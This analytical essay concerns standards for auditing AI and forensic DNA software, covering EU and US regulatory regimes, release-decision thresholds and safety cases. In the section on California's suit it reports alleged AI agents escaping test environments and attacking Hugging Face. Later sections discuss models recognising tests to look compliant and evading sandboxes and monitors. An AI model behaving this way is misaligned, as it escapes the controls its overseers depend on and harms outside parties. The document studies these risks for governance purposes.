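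Before using DNA software in casework, a laboratory tests it on samples from known contributors. Jin and colleagues treat these tests as audits in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*. They aren't third-party audits in the usual sense, because the laboratory wants to use the product it is checking. In 2020 the standards board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences published ASB 018, which includes requirements for the tests. According to the standard's fact sheet, the tests should establish the range of DNA profiles for which the software works well enough to use.

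Jin and colleagues analysed five reports on STRmix, written between 2016 and 2024 by laboratories in New York City (two reports), Colorado, Palm Beach County and Maryland. They first extracted every action in the standard that follows the word "shall". Where the wording was ambiguous, they adopted the most permissive reading and looked for a passage in each report that could satisfy it. All five audits could be read as compliant this way. They then worked out what the standard's writers had wanted at each stage of an audit, compared that with what the laboratories did, and found that all five audits fell short at every stage.

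Jin and colleagues deliberately read the standard permissively to find out what it allows. An accreditation body might read it more strictly. Only the Maryland report claims to comply with ASB 018, and three of the others predate it. The sample is also small, with five of probably about 100 such reports, and all five concern one program. Two of the co-authors often testify as experts in criminal cases involving DNA software. None of this weakens the main result much, because one inadequate audit that meets every requirement is enough to show a gap in the standard's wording.

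| Wording in ASB 018 | What would satisfy it | What laboratories did |
|---|---|---|
| "Consider" the effect of misjudging the number of contributors | Observing whether the likelihood ratio goes up or down | Two laboratories measured errors using the true number, not an analyst's estimate |
| "Address" precision | A brief test of almost any kind | Maryland used one four-person sample, and Palm Beach cited tests of an earlier version |
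| Perform "sufficient" studies | Any number of samples, without a justification | Maryland tested 17 five-person mixtures and New York 40 |
| Use samples that "represent" the intended casework | A statement that the software suits its purpose | No laboratory specified its intended range |

The problem in the first row had serious consequences in one of the New York audits. Analysts underestimated the number of contributors in 25 of the 40 five-person mixtures, and the software then wrongly excluded some true contributors. An auditor who enters the true number will never see this error, but it can happen in any real case, where nobody knows the true number. ASB 018 requires laboratories to measure accuracy and, separately, to evaluate the analyst's inputs, so a laboratory can do both without measuring how the inputs affect accuracy.

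The word "sufficient" also permits tests too small to support a strong conclusion. If each mixture counts as one test, a laboratory that saw no errors in 17 five-person mixtures could say with 95% confidence only that the error rate for such mixtures was below about 16%. With no errors in 40 mixtures, the limit would be about 7%. A laboratory might have good reasons to accept either figure, but ASB 018 doesn't require it to explain them.

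ASB 018 defines validation by "predetermined specifications" but never requires a laboratory to write any down. Without them, almost any result could be acceptable. In Maryland's tests, the false positive rate reached 1.3% and the false negative rate 16%, yet the report concludes that the software performed "as expected". One of the New York reports describes its false positives as "not a failure of STRmix". None of the five audits ruled out any type of sample because of the errors it found, although that was the main purpose of the exercise. Instead, several reports said a trained analyst would notice a doubtful result, although no laboratory had tested whether analysts do.

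### What courts did with a claim of compliance

In *U.S. v. Anderson*, the court held a Daubert hearing to decide whether a jury should hear the results of one DNA program. The court found that the program complied with ASB 018 and with another forensic group's guidelines, and counted this in favour of admitting the evidence. If an audit as thin as the five above can comply, compliance should have added little to the judge's confidence. The program in *Anderson* may still have been reliable, and its audit may have been thorough.

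In *U.S. v. Ortiz* and *U.S. v. Johnston*, the courts excluded the software's results because the samples fell outside the range that the laboratories had validated. In *U.S. v. Lewis*, the court admitted some results and excluded others after considering similar issues. The judges could make these rulings because a laboratory had stated the limits of its evidence. If a laboratory states no limits, a defendant has nothing comparable to rely on, so a less careful audit may be easier to defend in court.

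### Which parts of a standard to fix

People who write standards have good reasons to use words such as "consider" and "sufficient". Laboratories receive different kinds of samples, and a laboratory that never analyses five-person mixtures shouldn't have to test them. Auditors need room for judgement when a case doesn't fit the rule. People are also more likely to adopt a standard that suits the way they already work. Jin and colleagues accept these points but warn that a standard can suit existing practice too well. Four of the five audits could satisfy ASB 018 although their reports show no sign that anyone was trying to, so the standard apparently required little that the laboratories weren't already doing.

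Precise wording is not enough either. The impact ratio is defined far more exactly than anything in ASB 018, but auditors could comply by calculating it from random numbers. They also disagreed about how to calculate it. By definition no ratio can exceed 1, but 54% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected had at least one that did, generally because auditors chose different groups for comparison. New York specified the measure but did not specify what data to use, which tools to cover or what result to accept.

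Jin and colleagues would have standards fix the steps of an audit but leave many of the values to the laboratory. A standard could require each laboratory to state the range of samples it intends to analyse and, before testing, which error rates it would accept, in terms that the results could contradict. It should also specify who does what, because the software's developer appears to have done some or all of the work in at least one of the five audits. Jin and colleagues advise standard writers to consider the least an audit could do to meet each requirement, and to involve defence lawyers as well as laboratories in the drafting.

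A laboratory could still set itself a generous limit, but if it declared in advance that it would accept a false negative rate of 16%, it would have to defend that number to a judge, which is harder than defending the phrase "as expected". This safeguard works only if somebody reads the report, and Jin and colleagues found only five reports in the public repository they searched. Gerchick and colleagues would require employers to send every bias audit to a central public archive and to keep old versions available, because some employers had replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address.

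The same approach could improve a standard for the chatbot whose developer claims that at most 1% of harmful requests get past its safeguards. The developer could satisfy a requirement to "consider" languages other than English by writing a paragraph. A better requirement would make the developer list the languages its users write in, state the acceptable failure rate for each before testing, and give the auditor enough requests in each language to check it. The developer would still choose its own limits, so the standard would need to name someone with the authority to reject them.

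## What laws and agreements ask auditors to find

A developer that publishes its own safety limit, such as 1% of harmful requests, can later reword or drop it. A law can make a criterion harder to escape and specify who judges it, when, and what happens after a bad result. The table compares nine European and American regimes as they stood in December 2026. Some do not require an outside audit but still shape the document an auditor would use if the company hired one.

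| Regime and status | Criterion | Outside check and level of assurance | Timing | Who sees the result | Consequence of a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, in force | The Act's duties, and codes the platform has joined | Independent auditor, reasonable assurance | Yearly, after launch | Regulators in full, the public with redactions | A written response within a month, possible fines by the Commission |
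| EU AI Act, conformity assessment, from December 2027 | The Act's requirements for high-risk systems | Approved outside body for some systems, self-assessment for most | Before sale | The outside body and the authorities | No certificate, so no sale, where an outside body is compulsory |
| EU code of practice, safety chapter, voluntary | The developer's framework, within the code's outline | Outside model tests, with exceptions, no level set | Mostly before release | The EU's AI Office, and the public in summary if necessary | The developer must weigh it, and the Commission can investigate |
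| California SB 53, in force | The developer's framework | None required | Developer's own report by release day | The public | Up to $1 million per violation |
| California SB 813, signed, criteria due by 2028 | Controls needed to comply with state law | Optional audit, no level set | None set | The client | A court may consider the audit |
| California AB 1405, signed | None, because it registers auditors | None required | None set | Not applicable | Not applicable |
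| Illinois SB 315, signed | Duties built around the developer's framework | Yearly independent audit | Yearly | The public, under the Act's publication rules | No release depends on it |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The developer's framework | None required | Developer's own report by release day | The public and the state | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| White House Accord, voluntary | Whether the company's controls work as intended | Independent assessment, no level set | None set | A committee of the company's board | The committee sees that the company fixes the problem |

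### Yearly audits of online platforms

The Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online services, covers AI that platforms use to rank posts, target advertisements or remove content. Article 37 requires every platform and search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor can't have sold the company other services on the same matters in the previous twelve months, can't audit it for more than ten years in a row, and can't accept a fee that depends on the result.

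The European Commission set the standard of evidence in a delegated regulation, a detailed rule made under powers in the main law. The auditor must reach reasonable assurance on each duty and give a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Comments can suggest improvements that would not change the conclusion, or can question the benchmark the platform used to judge itself. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative.

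A platform that breaks one duty out of forty therefore gets the same overall opinion as a platform that breaks thirty. False alarms also add up, as in any audit of many criteria. If auditors had an independent 5% chance of wrongly failing a platform on each of forty duties, a fully compliant platform would get a negative opinion about 87% of the time. Readers learn much more from the conclusions on individual duties than from the overall opinion.

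The first published audits, from late 2024, fit this pattern. Many platforms received a negative overall opinion although their auditors, mostly large accounting firms, found them compliant with most individual duties. Auditors also declined to give conclusions on some duties that the Commission was already investigating. They had reason to avoid contradicting a regulator, but readers did not get an independent view of the duties most in dispute.

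Some of the duties are easy to audit. Platforms must offer at least one way of ranking content that doesn't rely on profiling the user, so an auditor can look for the option and test whether it works. Article 35 is much vaguer, requiring "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against risks such as harm to minors. An auditor needs a benchmark to apply these words, and the delegated regulation requires the platform to hand over the benchmarks it uses. The auditor can object to a weak benchmark, but because the auditor starts from the platform's choices, the platform may end up being judged by its own standard.

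After a negative or qualified opinion, the platform has a month to explain in writing how it will follow the auditor's recommendations. It may reject a recommendation if it explains why and describes what it will do instead. It must send the complete audit report to the Commission and its national regulator, and within three months publish a version, which may leave out confidential information. The auditor can't issue fines, but the Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, and it doesn't need an auditor's finding to start an investigation. It began investigating X, the social network, in December 2023, before the first audits were due, and fined the company €120 million two years later.

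The Act's one safeguard before a launch is that a platform must do its own risk assessment before introducing a feature likely to have a critical effect on its risks. In April 2024 the Commission opened a case against TikTok for launching a programme in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos, without having assessed the risks first. TikTok withdrew the programme and made a binding commitment not to bring it back. The Commission acted within weeks instead of waiting for a yearly audit, but users already had the feature.

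### The releases that wait for an outsider

Of the nine regimes, only the EU's AI Act can require an outsider's finding before a system is released, and it does so for a minority of systems. Its conformity assessment applies to "high-risk" systems, which include tools for hiring, credit scoring and border control, and AI safety components in products such as medical devices. The company must complete the assessment before it sells the system. These duties start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

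For most of the listed uses, the company does the assessment itself. It checks its own quality management and technical documents against the Act, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark, which indicates that a product meets EU rules. A company that sells a hiring tool in Europe therefore won't need an outside auditor, but New York City already requires one for employers that use such a tool.

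Biometric systems, such as face recognition, can require a stricter procedure. A developer that has fully applied harmonised standards, the technical standards that European standards bodies write to accompany a law, may either assess the system itself or hire a notified body. A notified body is an organisation that a national authority has approved to certify products. If no such standards exist, or the developer hasn't applied them in full, it must hire a notified body. AI in a medical device or a lift follows the procedure for that product, which often already involves a notified body.

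A notified body has stronger powers than most of the evaluators who now test AI models. It can examine the training and test data, demand further evidence, and run its own tests if the developer's don't satisfy it. It can ask for the trained model, including its parameters, only if other ways of checking have failed. If it refuses a certificate, it must give reasons, and the developer can appeal but can't sell the system in the meantime. A certificate lasts at most four years for the listed uses and five for regulated products, and a substantial change to the system requires a new assessment.

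The developer bears the burden of proof, because the system stays off the market until the evidence satisfies the notified body. But the Act does not define how much assurance the body needs. Two notified bodies could read the same requirement for an "appropriate level of accuracy" and ask for very different numbers of tests, unless a harmonised standard sets the number.

The EU AI Act does not class a general-purpose chatbot as high-risk just for being powerful, but it puts separate duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes that these models pose "systemic risk" once their training has used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers can follow a code of practice to show that they meet these duties, and its safety and security chapter is the part closest to an audit. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, xAI signed only that chapter, and Meta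 refused to sign.

A signatory writes a safety framework in which it defines tiers of risk and states which risks it will accept. It then tests each model and may release the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. The code also requires qualified outside evaluators to test the model, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or the signatory searched early and found nobody suitable, for instance after a public call lasting 20 business days. A signatory that finds nobody suitable must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

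The code comes closer than any American regime to making developers wait for outside evaluators before releasing a frontier model, but the developer still decides whether to release it. If an evaluator reported that 5% of harmful requests get past the safeguards, the developer could weigh this result against others and still release the model. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, sees the developer's report around the time of release. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the underlying duties.

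### State laws in America

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a safety framework and follow it. By the day it releases a new frontier model, a large developer must also publish a report that summarises its assessment of catastrophic risks and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The developer may lawfully report that none did. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation, including for failing to follow the framework or making misleading claims about compliance. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable in the circumstances.

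New York's RAISE Act, amended in 2026 to follow the same model, applies from 1 January 2027. It sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting serious safety incidents, compared with 15 days in California, and triples the maximum penalty for repeat violations. It doesn't require an outside audit either.

Illinois goes further with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes the act as requiring frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, with rules on auditor access, record retention and publication of results. Developers must also publish a framework on catastrophic risk, update it annually, and issue a transparency report before deploying a new or modified frontier model.

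The developer writes that transparency report, so it can still release a model without waiting for the auditor. At OpenAI's 2026 pace of a flagship model about every 60 days, a yearly audit would cover around six models, and customers would have switched from most of them to newer ones before the auditor reported. Such an audit could still establish whether the company followed its procedures throughout the year, which is more useful for future releases than for those already out.

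California added two laws on auditors in 2026. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bans anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. SB 813 covers a smaller group, called independent verification organisations. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the text that the governor signed on 9 September. By 1 January 2028, a state agency must publish criteria for recognising these organisations, taking account of technical expertise, independence and conflicts of interest. An organisation may accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, but not payment that depends on the outcome.

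SB 813 leaves most of the standard of evidence to the organisations that apply for recognition. Each proposes its own benchmarks, metrics and methods, which the agency considers when deciding whether to recognise it. One applicant could propose 299 tests for a 1% claim, and another could propose 60 tests and a set of interviews. The agency can reject the weaker proposal, but the law doesn't require it to set a minimum. Recognised organisations report yearly to the legislature on their methods, funding and governance, but not on their findings about particular companies.

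No developer has to hire one of these organisations. The office of Senator McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes the law as a "voluntary flexible framework". The incentive to take part depends on how much an audit helps a developer in court, and the legislature reduced that benefit as the bill developed. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the March 2025 version gave developers civil immunity for harm caused by a model that a recognised private body had certified. A draft recorded in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) instead created a rebuttable presumption, in lawsuits over injury or property damage, that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. In the final law, an audit done to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a lawsuit.

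Suppose a certified model helps someone break into a hospital's computers, and a patient sues the developer. With immunity, the patient loses even if the certifier did poor work. With a rebuttable presumption, the patient must produce evidence that the developer was careless, and most of that evidence is inside the company. Under the final law, the developer can show the audit to the court, and the patient's lawyers can point out that the auditor sent only 60 requests. A false pass does far less damage when the court can examine the auditor's work. But developers also have less reason to pay for an audit, which may leave the new organisations with few clients.

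Virginia has only begun this process. Its HB 797 directs a state commission to study a licensing system for auditors and recommend legislation.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page commitment to four layers of control. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of its text. Each company will monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, and have an internal team check that this monitoring works. Each will also "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", and a committee of independent directors will receive the reports and ensure that the company fixes any problems.

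Under the Accord, the outside auditor assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". Accountants distinguish between a control's design (whether it would be good enough if it worked) and its operation (whether it works as designed). The Accord's wording fits operation. If a developer intends its filter to block half of all harmful requests and it does, the auditor can report that it operates as intended. The auditor could also criticise the design, but the Accord doesn't require the company to ask for that.

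According to an article in National Law Review, the Accord has no legal force and sets no penalties, auditor qualifications, independence rules, testing methods or duty to publish. The public may therefore have to rely on the companies' own accounts of whether they passed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that no government body appoints a common auditor, although the signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The text also acknowledges that legislators may one day turn the commitments into law.

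Desai (2026, in *Schellman CEO*), who heads a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, argues that two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. A developer could hire the firm that helped design its controls, agree a narrow scope and receive a favourable report, which customers might mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai wants minimum qualifications for auditors, disclosure of conflicts of interest, defined criteria and independent review of auditors' work.

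Desai's firm would gain if companies had to hire accredited assessors, which is a reason to be more cautious about that remedy than about her diagnosis. Anyone can check the diagnosis against the one-page text, and the other two accounts, neither by an auditing firm, describe the same omissions. Accreditation alone would not prevent narrow audits, since an accredited firm can also agree to a narrow scope. Desai does say that reports should state what they leave out.

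ITPro reports that OpenAI counts its November agreements with outside assessors towards its Accord commitments. Those agreements set much more specific questions than the Accord requires, so another signatory could comply with far less. Readers who knew only that both companies had complied would not see any difference between them.

### Auditing a company against its own policy

The AI Act's conformity assessment and the Digital Services Act both use an outside standard, although platforms supply many of the benchmarks under the latter. Under SB 53, the RAISE Act, SB 315 and the Accord, an auditor would judge the company mainly against something the company wrote or intended. The European code is in between, because developers choose their own limits but the code prescribes much of what their frameworks must contain.

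Judging companies by their own policies rewards vague policies. Suppose two developers sell chatbots in California. The first promises in its framework to let through at most 1% of harmful requests, and to check this by sending 628 new harmful requests and allowing at most two failures. Its chatbot actually lets through 1.4%, so it would fail that check more than 99% of the time. The second promises "appropriate safeguards to limit harmful answers", and its chatbot lets through 8%. An auditor who finds a filter, a review committee and minutes of its meetings can reasonably conclude that the second company has kept its promise.

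The safer chatbot fails the audit that the worse one passes, and its developer may also owe a penalty, since SB 53 punishes failure to follow the published framework. The state can test every number a developer adds to its framework, while a general phrase does not add this risk, so a lawyer reviewing the draft would probably suggest deleting the numbers. SB 53 also lets a developer loosen a limit before missing it, if the developer publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

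Some rules limit how vague a developer's framework can be. SB 53 requires the framework to describe the thresholds the developer uses to identify catastrophic risk, and the European code requires risk tiers to be measurable. An accountant following ISAE 3000 should accept an engagement only if the criteria are suitable, and an undefined term like "appropriate safeguards" is unlikely to qualify. But the Accord doesn't require auditors to follow that standard, and a developer that one auditor turns away can ask another.

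The risk of public embarrassment also restrains companies, because journalists and rivals can compare published frameworks. The strength of this restraint depends on whether readers notice the difference between a finding of compliance with a strict policy and one with a loose policy. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly built system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people". This could easily happen if auditors sign off on vague frameworks.

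Supporters of company-written policies reply that fixed technical rules go out of date. If a legislature in 2024 had set a limit on SWE-bench Verified scores, auditors in 2026 would have been enforcing a coding test that OpenAI had found to be faulty. The article in National Law Review argues that a duty to have effective controls and independent testing may last considerably longer than a rule about how to build a model. Developers also know things about their systems that legislators don't.

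The reply is a strong argument against laws that fix a particular test or score, but it does not justify leaving the whole criterion to the company. A law can require a developer to state a measurable limit and a method for checking it, while letting the developer choose both. The European code does roughly this for its risk tiers. Legislators can also delegate the details to a body that updates them. SB 813 requires the agency to review its criteria regularly as technology changes, although those criteria concern auditors, not models.

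One practical weakness of outside standards is that auditors can't use them until they are finished. The EU planned to apply most of its high-risk rules from August 2026, but postponed them largely because the harmonised standards weren't ready. A company can write its own policy in a few weeks, and during the delay that policy may be the only specific criterion an auditor has, which makes its precision more important.

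### California's case against OpenAI

A company can be sued over its public promises without any audit. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over its agents' July attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its models in secure environments under robust monitoring, while failing to follow its internal policies and missing signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

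No court has ruled on these allegations. The state makes them "based on information and belief", a legal phrase for claims that the party making them thinks are true but may not know first-hand. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified, and that OpenAI had made an extensive and transparent effort to address it.

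The first of the state's two claims is that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. An auditor could compare an internal policy with the logs and report that OpenAI broke it. To win on deception, the state must also connect the breach to what OpenAI told the public and show that its statements were likely to mislead people. A promise of "robust" monitoring leaves OpenAI's lawyers more room to argue over its meaning than a promise to check every flagged session within an hour. Vague policies therefore give a company some protection in court as well as in an audit.

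The second claim is public nuisance. The state must prove that there was a substantial and unreasonable interference with the public and that OpenAI's conduct caused it. An auditor doesn't have to prove harm or its cause. A developer that promised to isolate its test systems but left a connection open has broken its policy, even if no agent used the connection.

Withholding records also has a different effect in court than in an audit. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. An auditor who presumes non-compliance could decline to pass the company on that basis alone. In court, the state must show that its claims are more likely true than not, and OpenAI's failure to volunteer records doesn't prove what they contain. But a judge can order a company to hand over records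 and punish it for refusing, while an auditor can only withdraw or report the refusal.

The evidence must also meet the court's rules. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's August report on the attack is the most detailed outside account, but it relies heavily on AI agents' reading of transcripts. In court, OpenAI's lawyers could question each of them about their method and ask the judge to exclude parts of the report. The state would probably need the transcripts themselves and witnesses who can explain them.

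The penalty depends on how a court counts violations. The state wants up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court found 80 violations, one for each loss of control, and held both named OpenAI companies liable, the penalty could reach $400,000. Counting each misleading statement or each person who relied on one could give a much larger total. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged practices, and the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state is asking a judge to order the company to change its practices. A judge could order OpenAI to strengthen its test environments and penalize it further if it didn't, whereas an auditor could only recommend the change.

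## What standard a release decision should require

A developer's management has to decide on a release before any harm has happened, whereas a court rules on harm afterward. Management can mistakenly release a system that doesn't comply or hold back one that does. How sure it needs to be depends on how serious each mistake would be.

### Deriving the threshold from the costs of error

Suppose that releasing a non-compliant chatbot would cause $500 million of extra harm, and that holding back a compliant one would cost $10 million in lost sales and lost benefits to users. Call these costs L and D, and let p be the probability, given all the evidence, that the chatbot doesn't comply. On average, releasing it costs pL and holding it back costs (1 − p)D. Releasing is cheaper when

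pL < (1 − p)D, which rearranges to p < D/(L + D).

If a wrong release costs $500 million and a wrong delay costs $10 million, management should delay when the probability that release would be a mistake exceeds 10/510, or about 2%. At a probability of 5%, releasing would cost $25 million on average and delaying $9.5 million. If the two mistakes cost the same, the threshold is 50%, which matches the "more likely than not" standard in civil suits. If a wrong release costs 1,000 times as much as a wrong delay, the threshold is about 0.1%.

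Only the ratio of L to D matters, so executives who can't agree on dollar figures may still agree that L is at least 50 times D. Under the formula, a one-in-fifty chance of losing $500 million is no worse than a certain loss of $10 million. A company or country that couldn't survive the larger loss should set a lower threshold. L also depends on how far the system exceeds the limit, since a chatbot that lets through 1.1% of harmful requests does hardly more damage than one that lets through 0.9%.

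### What a pass is worth

Suppose a developer claims that at most 1% of harmful requests get past its chatbot's safeguards. Before the audit, the auditor puts the chance of non-compliance at 20%, perhaps because one in five of the developer's earlier versions exceeded the limit. For simplicity, assume that non-compliant chatbots let through 2% of harmful requests and compliant ones 0.1%.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 such chatbots are non-compliant. The lenient rule, which allows up to three failures in 100 requests, passes practically all 800 compliant chatbots and about 172 of the others. A chatbot that passes therefore has a 172 in 972 chance of being non-compliant, or about 18%. The strict rule, which allows no failures in 299 requests, passes about 593 compliant chatbots and, on average, 0.5 non-compliant ones. The chance that a chatbot that passes is non-compliant falls to about 0.08%.

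Without an audit, management should release the chatbot only if a wrong release would be less than four times as bad as a wrong delay. A pass under a lenient standard raises that limit to about 4.7 times, so it would hardly ever change the decision. A pass under a strict standard raises it to about 1,250 times.

A failure, unlike a pass, is stronger evidence when the test is lenient. A chatbot that fails the lenient test is almost certainly non-compliant. One that fails the strict test is non-compliant only about 49% of the time, because roughly 207 of the 800 compliant chatbots fail it too. Management should usually respond to a strict failure with more tests, unless there are many failures.

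These figures assume that the tests measure real behaviour. If a non-compliant chatbot had a 10% chance of looking compliant during the audit, because it recognised the tests or the developer supplied a safer version, about 15 of the 200 non-compliant chatbots would pass the strict test. A pass would then leave a 2.5% chance of non-compliance, some 30 times the original figure, and even unlimited testing would only reduce this to about 2.4%. The lenient figure would rise only from 17.7% to 17.9%, because a lenient pass was already weak evidence. Repetitive test prompts also weaken the result, even without this problem. If 299 requests built from templates carry only as much information as 157 independent ones, a strict pass leaves about a 1.2% chance of non-compliance.

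| Cost of a wrong release, as a multiple of a wrong delay | Release if the chance of non-compliance is below | No audit (20%) | Lenient pass (18%) | Strict pass (0.08%) | Strict pass, 10% chance of misleading tests (2.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Release | Release | Release | Release |
| 10 | 9.1% | Hold | Hold | Release | Release |
| 50 | 2.0% | Hold | Hold | Release | Hold |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Hold | Hold | Release | Hold |

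If wrongly releasing a system is 50 times as harmful as wrongly withholding it, the decision depends on whether the chance that the tests are misleading is above or below about 8%. No sampling formula gives that chance, and much of the disagreement over release standards comes from people guessing it differently.

### Requiring the developer to show safety first

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) comes close to presuming non-compliance. It proposes that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, meaning that it poses no unacceptable risk. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments.

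A safety case breaks one large claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each. For the chatbot, the developer might argue that at most 1% of the test requests got through, that the requests resemble real use, that the chatbot behaves the same way outside tests, and that customers will get the tested version. If the claims are independent and the developer is 95% sure of each, it can be only about 81% sure that all four are true. To get the chance of error below 2%, it must be about 99.5% sure of each. A safety case is therefore a demanding standard of proof only if reviewers add up the doubts, rather than just checking that every claim has some evidence attached.

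Backup protections make harm less likely, because all of them must fail for it to occur. If a sandbox and a monitor each fail 10% of the time, independently, both fail 1% of the time. But a model capable enough to escape the sandbox may also be good at evading the monitor, and then the joint failure rate could be close to 10%.

Developers have moved towards this standard in their own policies. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), Anthropic's policy at the time called for an "affirmative case" that identified the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explained how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, went further and proposed structured safety documentation before the company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run, though it called full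 safety cases an "aspirational north star".

The proposal covers how OpenAI trains models to behave, how it contains them and how it monitors them. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese-language summary by 卜淑情 (Bu Shuqing), describes the surrounding procedure. A colleague looks for flaws in the argument and estimates the risk separately in a dissenting report, which the training team must answer. A research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the case, and each can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the argument. OpenAI must have a plan ready to pause all affected training if someone finds a flaw that could invalidate the argument, such as a new security hole.

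The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that these guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they don't determine when OpenAI may use a model internally or sell it. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said the company had already introduced safety cases, and described a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to customers.

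The argument for requiring proof before release is that some accidents would do too much harm to be acceptable as lessons. The Straits Times' *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety* quotes Hassan Shahidi, head of the non-profit Flight Safety Foundation: "Do not wait for a catastrophe to build the safety architecture." Shahidi says aviation learnt through accidents. He also expects people to adopt a technology more willingly when they are confident that someone is managing its risks. If he is right, higher demand would offset some of the cost of delay.

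Critics doubt that developers can meet this standard. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026), thinks that fully adopting OpenAI's list would be far better than current practice but wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries about arguments that enumerate risks, presumably because a list can include only the risks somebody has thought of. He would also count a model's attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even when a safeguard stops it, which seems right because a blocked attempt is still strong evidence about the model.

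OpenAI concedes that it may be unable to make its safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. Supporters can reply that this difficulty is a reason to wait, since a developer that can't explain why a system is safe has no grounds for calling it safe. They can also point to OpenAI's statement that the new requirements slow its releases without stopping them. But the company both writes and judges its safety cases, so outsiders can't tell whether it kept releasing models because the evidence was good or because the reviewers were lenient.

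### Raising the standard with the stakes

Brundage and colleagues would base the required level of assurance on what the audit costs and how much harm its errors could do. A lower AI Assurance Level may be enough where errors would do little harm, because a deeper audit would cost more than the extra confidence is worth. They suggest higher levels for the risks that worry people most and for companies with strong incentives to cut corners.

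Their rough cost estimates show why this makes sense. An AAL-2 audit costs at least $400,000 more than an AAL-1 audit. If a wrong release would do $500 million of harm, the deeper audit pays for itself by making a wrong release less likely by under a tenth of a percentage point. If the harm would be $5 million, the audit would have to lower that chance by eight percentage points.

Higher stakes require relatively few extra tests but much more confidence that the tests aren't misleading. In the chatbot example, 132 clean tests are enough when a wrong release is 50 times as bad as a wrong delay, and 288 are enough when it is 1,000 times as bad. Over the same range, the chance of misleading tests that the auditor can tolerate falls from roughly 8% to about 0.4%. To get from 8% to 0.4%, the auditor needs the access, records and time that distinguish the higher assurance levels, because sending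 more requests isn't enough.

The weakness of a sliding standard is that somebody has to judge the stakes before the audit. In *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) mainly analysed the first version of Anthropic's safety framework, which sorted models into safety levels. She found that the definitions of the levels were open-ended and the numerical thresholds were not rigorously justified. A developer benefits from arguing for a lower tier, and the lighter audit that follows is less likely to reveal that the tier was wrong. Kasirzadeh wants ways to hold developers accountable for classifying a model as less dangerous than it is.

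A regulator could sort systems by facts that are harder to dispute, such as how far a system trails the state of the art. But a weak model that recommends drug doses can do more harm than a strong one that edits photographs, so the regulator would also need to consider how each system is used. It could place doubtful cases in the higher tier until tests justify moving them down.

The highest levels of a sliding standard also can't be applied yet, because AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't feasible. Brundage and colleagues propose pilots and research funding to make them feasible. Until then, a company could meet the highest standard available and still fall short of what the cost formula requires for the worst harms.

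### Presuming compliance and enforcing afterwards

Cen and Alur presume compliance in their analysis, but they say their results apply equally to the opposite presumption, so they are not arguing for it. California and New York come closer to endorsing a presumption of compliance, because their frontier AI laws let developers release a model without outside approval and penalise breaches later.

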